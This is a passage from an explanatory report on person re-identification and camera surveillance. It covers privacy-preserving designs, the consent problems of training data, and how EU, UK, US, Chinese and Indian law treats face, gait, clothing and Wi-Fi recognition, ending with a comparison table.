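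Fu and colleagues also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether someone's pictures were in a model's training set. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had developed such an attack for re-ID in *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification*. In the CityGuard test, the attacker's precision fell from 81.5% without noise to 54.3% at the setting labelled ε = 2, compared with 50% for guessing.

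That is useful evidence about the people whose pictures trained the model, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could recognise a passer-by from a stored embedding. An operator that still finds the right person in 90.8% of searches can follow people, whatever effect the noise has on membership attacks.

### Measuring movement without keeping anyone enrolled

Many operators don't need to recognise individuals for long, or at all. To count visitors, a camera can detect each person, follow them across a line in the picture, add one to a total and discard the frame. It sends out the total and doesn't compute an embedding. *Video-to-Text Pedestrian Monitoring (VTPM)* (2024) proposes monitoring pedestrians at road junctions through text instead of stored video. Text leaves out the face and gait, but an entry that describes someone's clothes and gives the exact time could still identify them.

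A system that measures journey times needs to match people only until their journeys end. Suppose a station wants to know how long passengers take to walk from the ticket gates to a platform. A camera at the gates computes an embedding for each passenger and keeps it in memory with the time. A second camera does the same on the platform. When two embeddings match, the system records only the walking time, such as 4 minutes 10 seconds, and deletes both embeddings. It deletes unmatched embeddings after 30 minutes.

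If 1,000 passengers come through in 15 minutes, the system holds at most about 2,000 gate embeddings at once. A station with 50,000 passengers a day would hold 1.5 million if it kept the embeddings for a month.

The matching doesn't have to be very accurate. Say the software matches 600 of the 1,000 passengers correctly, matches 100 to the wrong person and misses the other 300. If the correct journeys average 4 minutes and the false ones average 7, the published average is 4.4 minutes. The false matches would ruin a record of one person's movements, but they raise this average by only 0.4 minutes. The station could enrol one passenger in ten and still get about 60 correct journeys. It should publish nothing for very quiet periods, when an average may describe only one passenger.

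A shopping centre that wants to know how many shops people visit has to recognise each visitor throughout the day. It can give each one a random number, then delete all the embeddings at midnight and start again with new numbers. For phones, software can combine each device's permanent address with a secret that changes daily and convert the result into a code. The code changes only once a day, and after the operator deletes the old secret, nobody can easily link a phone's old and new codes. This doesn't work for embeddings, because two pictures of the same person never produce exactly the same embedding, so their codes would be unrelated.

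Even if people are assigned new numbers every day, someone who passes the same gate at 8:02 each morning may be easy to follow from their routine. Deleting each day's records of individual movements and keeping only totals prevents this.

A live face recognition system protects most passers-by from later searches if it immediately deletes face templates that don't match its watchlist. If the police add someone to the watchlist tomorrow, they can't use deleted templates to find out where that person was today. Deletion doesn't protect people already on the list or limit whom the police can add before the next deployment.

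All these designs require trust in whoever controls the software. At the station, an operator could change the time limit from 30 minutes to 30 days, and passengers would see no difference. An inspector would have to check the software running on the cameras, the server's memory, any backups and any ordinary video from which the operator could recompute the embeddings.

Hackers and employees are a risk too. Amar and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on the security company Verkada, in which hackers accessed video from over 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals and prisons. They also cite reports that Tesla employees shared private recordings from customers' cars. Cameras that can send out only totals would have exposed much less, provided nobody could turn their video back on remotely.

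### Whose pictures train the software

A system that stores nothing about passers-by may still have been built using pictures of people who never agreed to their use. Zhang and Zhao (2025) point out in *More effort is needed to protect pedestrian privacy* that researchers often collect large datasets in public places without consent or anonymisation.

The re-ID version of DukeMTMC, a well-known dataset of Duke University footage, contains 36,411 images of 1,404 people. Zhang and colleagues report that the dataset was taken down because of privacy concerns, but Balasubramanian was still testing models on it in January 2026. Taking down the official copy doesn't delete the copies researchers have already downloaded, or remove what trained models have learned from them.

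Developers could train on disguised pictures instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest this because their re-ID network reached 91.6% rank-1 accuracy on original Market-1501 pictures, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary network. But they trained it on both original and disguised pictures, so the result doesn't show that disguised pictures alone would be enough. *Data-Driven but Privacy-Conscious* (2023) proposes replacing whole people in training data, not only their faces, with synthetic ones.

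Other methods train on generated images of virtual people. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) does this and tries to reduce the difference between virtual and real images. Training on generated images avoids the need to film passers-by, but the image generator itself may have learned from photographs of real people.

Consent is simplest to get from volunteers, but there are few of them. The 22 participants in the CHIRLA dataset are enough for some tests but probably too few to train a network that works on people outside the dataset.

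Federated training keeps footage at the site that recorded it. Each site trains a copy of the network on its own footage and sends only the updated network to a central server, which averages the copies and returns the result. *From Laboratory to Real World* (2025) tested decentralised training for matching people between ordinary and infrared cameras and found no significant effect on how well the models generalised. The result is encouraging for organisations that can't share footage, but it covers only one kind of re-identification.

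Federated training keeps footage on site, so there is no central collection for someone to steal or misuse. But each site still has its footage, and membership attacks on the trained network can reveal whose pictures it was trained on. Sites can also film passers-by without their consent.

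## What the law restricts, and what falls outside it

Several laws can apply to the same camera. Some apply as soon as it records a recognisable person. Stricter ones apply when software measures the body to identify someone, and some of the strictest cover only faces, only live searches or only police use. Software that follows people by their clothes may therefore be legal where a face search is not.

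### Any recording of a recognisable person

EU data protection law covers personal data, which is information about anyone who is or could be identified. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to shops, councils and most other operators, and the Law Enforcement Directive applies to police. The EU's Court of Justice treats video images of people as personal data if someone can link the images to a particular person, as Nguyen and colleagues explain in their legal analysis.

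In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, said that a whole video surveillance system should be treated as processing data about identifiable people, even if a police force identifies only a few suspects in the video. It reasoned that video surveillance exists to identify people when necessary, and it rejected the argument that everyone else recorded remains anonymous.

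The law therefore still covers a trail labelled "person 4471" instead of with a name. The operator needs a lawful reason to record people, must delete the data when it no longer needs it, and must normally let people see what it holds on them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these duties also apply once a police force runs an object-search model on footage that contains people, even if the model was trained without pictures of people.

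The directive also restricts decisions that software makes alone, including by profiling, if they seriously affect someone. Nguyen and colleagues think a re-ID search will rarely count as such a decision, because investigators check the results against other evidence before acting.

### When the data is biometric

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) quotes the UK definition of biometric data, which is nearly the same as the EU's. The data must come from "specific technical processing", relate to someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and allow or confirm their unique identification. A face template computed from an ordinary photograph meets this definition, but the photograph itself doesn't.

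The GDPR bans the use of biometric data to uniquely identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Police can use such data only where strictly necessary. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces to find people whom courts had banned from its shops.

British shops have more freedom to use biometric data. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows them to do so without consent if this is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, asking for consent would defeat that purpose, and there is a substantial public interest. The ICO investigated Facewatch, which supplies many of the shops, and closed the case in 2023 after the company agreed to focus on repeat and serious offenders.

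These laws are harder to enforce against a company abroad. The ICO fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million in 2022. UK data protection law covers a foreign company with no UK office if it monitors the behaviour of people in the UK. In October 2026, Clearview was still arguing that its technology doesn't monitor their behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company also argued that an order to delete data could end its business.

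### Live and retrospective searches in the EU

The EU's AI Act goes further than data protection law by banning particular uses. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. Police may still use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

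Even when an exception applies, the country must first pass a law that permits such searches, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

The Act counts a live search with a short delay as real time, to prevent evasion. Retrospective searches face lighter rules. When police look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must get approval in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. That exemption would probably cover much of the French plan to compare pictures of looters with mugshots, so the approval rule would rarely help someone the software misidentifies at that stage.

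The Act's rules on retrospective searches do not apply yet. They are part of its requirements for high-risk systems, which an amendment postponed for law enforcement systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and also added new prohibited practices. The amendment did not postpone the ban on live searches. Until December 2027, police data protection law and national law are the main limits on searching stored video.

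The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, so a shop that scans faces for its own purposes comes under the GDPR instead. A separate ban prohibits anyone from building or expanding a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. It is aimed at companies such as Clearview, which assemble their galleries this way.

### How much discretion British police have

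The UK has no law specifically about police face recognition. Police rely on their general common law powers, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law. The Home Office estimates that to understand the cameras on their high street, a Croydon resident would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own documents.

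Courts have therefore had to decide whether these rules are clear enough. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police, whose cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping and at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour for three reasons. The force's policies left officers too much choice over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. In its data protection assessment, the force wrongly assumed that the scans didn't interfere with the right to private life. It had also not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. The court did not find live recognition disproportionate.

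The Metropolitan Police then wrote more detailed rules, and the challenge to them by Thompson and Carlo failed in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) lists the three situations in which the policy allows live recognition: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Officers must also assess whether each use is proportionate, including whether the cameras might discourage protest.

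Thompson and Carlo argued that "operational experience", one of the grounds for choosing a hotspot, let officers follow their instincts. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data. They refused to admit the expert reports on how much of London the policy covers, because a power can be broad and still have clear limits. That reasoning follows from the question they had to answer, but it doesn't resolve the practical complaint that the rules can allow cameras across much of the city.

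The claimants also did not argue that the Met had neglected its equality duty, one of the points on which Bridges won. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) says the challenge was narrowly framed and left significant questions unanswered. A future claimant could still challenge a particular deployment as disproportionate, or a force's testing for bias as inadequate.

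Retrospective searches have attracted less litigation, although police make more than 25,000 of them a month using the Police National Database's photographs of people they have arrested. The Home Office also asked when police should be able to search other government databases. Including passport photographs, which the government keeps for 80 years, would extend a search to most of the population.

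### What the UK government plans

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a statutory framework for police and other public bodies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police will have to test the technology independently for bias by age, sex or race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police could use face recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". How much that last condition restricts police will depend on how strictly Parliament words it, because someone wanted by the police could be present on almost any busy London street.

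The plans are not yet law. The Police Reform Bill that is to contain them had not gone to Parliament by 17 November, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the proposals but asked how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes the bill as covering law enforcement and limited safeguarding uses in England and Wales.

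Councils and shops remain under general data protection law, with the ICO as the main regulator. Councils must also take account of the government's Surveillance Camera Code, but shops do not have to. The government plans a separate legal code for businesses, and Webster has asked how anyone will enforce it. Page's *Two cameras, two rules*, a response to the consultation, proposes a single set of standards for police and private cameras in public spaces. This would suit places where a shop and a police van scan the same pavement, although shop staff have narrower powers of arrest than the police and a weaker claim to act for the public.

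The ICO wants to keep its own role in any new system. It supports responsible police use but insists that data protection law "must remain central" (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026).

### The United States: states and cities

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition or biometric privacy, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

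Illinois has the best-known state law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must inform people in writing and get a written release before it scans their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any other harm. In 2024 the state stopped people from claiming separately for each repeated scan. A shop can't get a written release from everyone who walks in, so matching customers' faces against a watchlist in real time would be a serious legal risk in Illinois.

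The Illinois law exempts state and local government, including the police. It is also less clear about faces without names. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Meta by a man who didn't use Facebook but appeared in friends' photographs. The court found that the law didn't cover the "face signatures" Facebook had computed from pictures of non-users, because the signatures could not identify those people. A company that matches unnamed visitors by face might try the same defence, but it would be weaker if the company kept the templates to recognise the same people again.

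Other places restrict the police directly. In 2019, San Francisco banned city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Portland, Oregon, later adopted a ban that also covers private businesses that serve the public. Such bans define the technology by its use of faces, so they can miss tools such as Veritone Track, which tracks people by other features.

Washington State comes closer to regulating re-ID, though its law also covers only faces. Its agencies generally need a warrant for live face recognition or "persistent tracking", which includes following someone by their face without knowing who they are. Tracking becomes persistent once the agency keeps the face template for more than 48 hours or links the data to something that makes the person identifiable.

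The US Constitution may protect people from long-term tracking, whatever method the police use. Baltimore police used aircraft to film most of the city for hours a day, in images where each person was only a dot. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that searching these recordings without a warrant probably violated the Fourth Amendment, because police could work out who a dot was from where it went. The same reasoning could apply to tracking someone for months by matching their clothing across cameras, though separate street cameras record far less of each journey.

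### China and India

China's Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology took effect on 1 June 2025. Operators may install face recognition in public places only if it is necessary for public security, and must put up clear signs. This condition restricts a shopping centre much more than it restricts the police. Operators can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. They must also register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. The Measures exempt research and algorithm training.

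China's general privacy law lists both biometric data and records of a person's movements as sensitive personal information. A record of someone's movements compiled from surveillance video could therefore qualify as sensitive even if the software matched only coats and bags, regardless of whether clothing counts as biometric data.

India has fewer limits. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for biometric data, and it exempts the investigation and prevention of crime from most of its duties. Under a separate law from 2022, police can take photographs, iris scans and records of "behavioural attributes" from people they arrest, and the government can keep these for 75 years.

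### Do clothing and build count as biometric?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that re-ID probably falls outside the EU's definition of biometric data. They accept that it meets the technical part of the definition, because the software turns a suspect's photograph into something like a template and compares it with people in the video. They doubt that it meets the other two parts. In low-resolution footage, the network usually matches a mixture of clothes, bags, hair and build. These soft biometrics are neither stable nor unique, and it is hard to tell which of them produced a given match.

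In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines on video devices. They treat sorting people by age and gender as outside the special rules for biometric data, as long as the software doesn't create templates to identify anyone. Nguyen and colleagues find no guidance on how many soft traits, such as age and gender, a system could combine before those rules applied. They warn that if every combination counted as biometric data, any AI search for a person by appearance would be biometric identification, and the difference between biometric and ordinary personal data would blur.

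But another passage in the same guidelines supports the opposite reading. If an operator stores templates to recognise visitors when they return to a shopping centre or move to another part of it, the Board treats this as biometric identification, even without names, because the system uses physical characteristics to single out and track individuals. English judges similarly held in the first Bridges ruling, in 2019, that police looking only for people on the watchlist were still processing biometric data to identify every passer-by uniquely.

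The AI Act also supports this reading. One of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret EU laws) lists body shape, posture and gait among the features that biometric identification can use. However, the Act defines identification as establishing someone's identity by comparison with a reference database. It is unclear whether a gallery of unnamed passers-by counts as such a database, or whether recognising someone again as "person 4471" establishes their identity.

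Whether a search counts as biometric should depend on what the software does. The argument by Nguyen and colleagues fits a typed search for a red jacket well, because the search selects people by something they can take off. It fits poorly when a model is built to recognise people after they change clothes, since the model has to use the body, hair or face, which can stay the same for months or years. An operator that doesn't know which cues its network uses has little basis for claiming that none of them is biometric.

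If clothing searches fall outside the definition, EU police could follow an unnamed person live across a city without breaking the AI Act's ban. They would still have to comply with ordinary data protection law, but wouldn't need a judge's approval under the Act.

The UK government has so far put clothing in a separate category. Its consultation calls software that matches bags, shoes and jackets "object recognition" and describes it as not using biometric data. In its example, police search hundreds of hours of CCTV for the route of a violent suspect in a particular jacket. The police are trying to trace a person, and a network that compares the whole body crop will use the suspect's build as well as the jacket.

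The consultation asked whether the new law should cover such tools. JUSTICE (2026), a UK legal charity, wants it to cover any technology police use to identify, match or monitor people. The law would then cover clothing searches without requiring a court to find out what a neural network had learned. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises rules for biometrics, face recognition "and similar technologies", a phrase broad enough to include clothing searches.

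### Gait and Wi-Fi

Gait is easier to classify than clothing in Europe because the legal definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. Nguyen and colleagues give gait as an example of one under the Law Enforcement Directive, and the Home Office lists recognising people by "the way they walk" as biometric. A silhouette model may rely more on build than on movement, but the definition can also cover build, which is a physical characteristic.

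American laws differ by state. Illinois protects retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Gait isn't on that list, and the law expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height and weight. Texas has a similar list. California's consumer privacy law covers "gait patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information, but it applies to businesses rather than the police. China has a voluntary national standard on protecting gait data.

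Such lists are unlikely to mention Wi-Fi sensing. In the EU and UK, recognising someone by how their body disturbs a signal would probably count as biometric, since the disturbance depends on their build and movement. But the software in the MultiGait study failed to recognise people on another day, so an operator could argue that the data doesn't allow unique identification. A sensor that only detects whether a room is occupied doesn't try to identify anyone. Phone tracking differs because a phone's address identifies a device, though the address can still be personal data if someone can link it to the owner.

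The table shows how the main rules apply in December 2026. The Illinois column covers the state's biometric privacy act, which doesn't apply to the police.

| Method | EU | UK | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face match | Police: banned, with narrow exceptions that need a national law and approval. Shops: usually need explicit consent | Police: allowed within human rights, equality and data protection law. Shops: possible without consent to prevent or detect crime | Companies need a written release |
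| Retrospective face match | Police: only if strictly necessary. AI Act approval rules start on 2 December 2027 | Police: only if strictly necessary, with no dedicated statute | Companies need a written release |
| Gait match | Biometric if it can identify someone, so largely the same rules as for faces | Biometric if it can identify someone | Probably not covered |
| Clothing search | Personal data. Probably not biometric for clothes alone, unclear if the software also uses the body | Personal data. The Home Office calls it object recognition | Not covered |
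| Wi-Fi sensing of bodies | Probably biometric if it can identify someone | Probably biometric if it can identify someone | Probably not covered |
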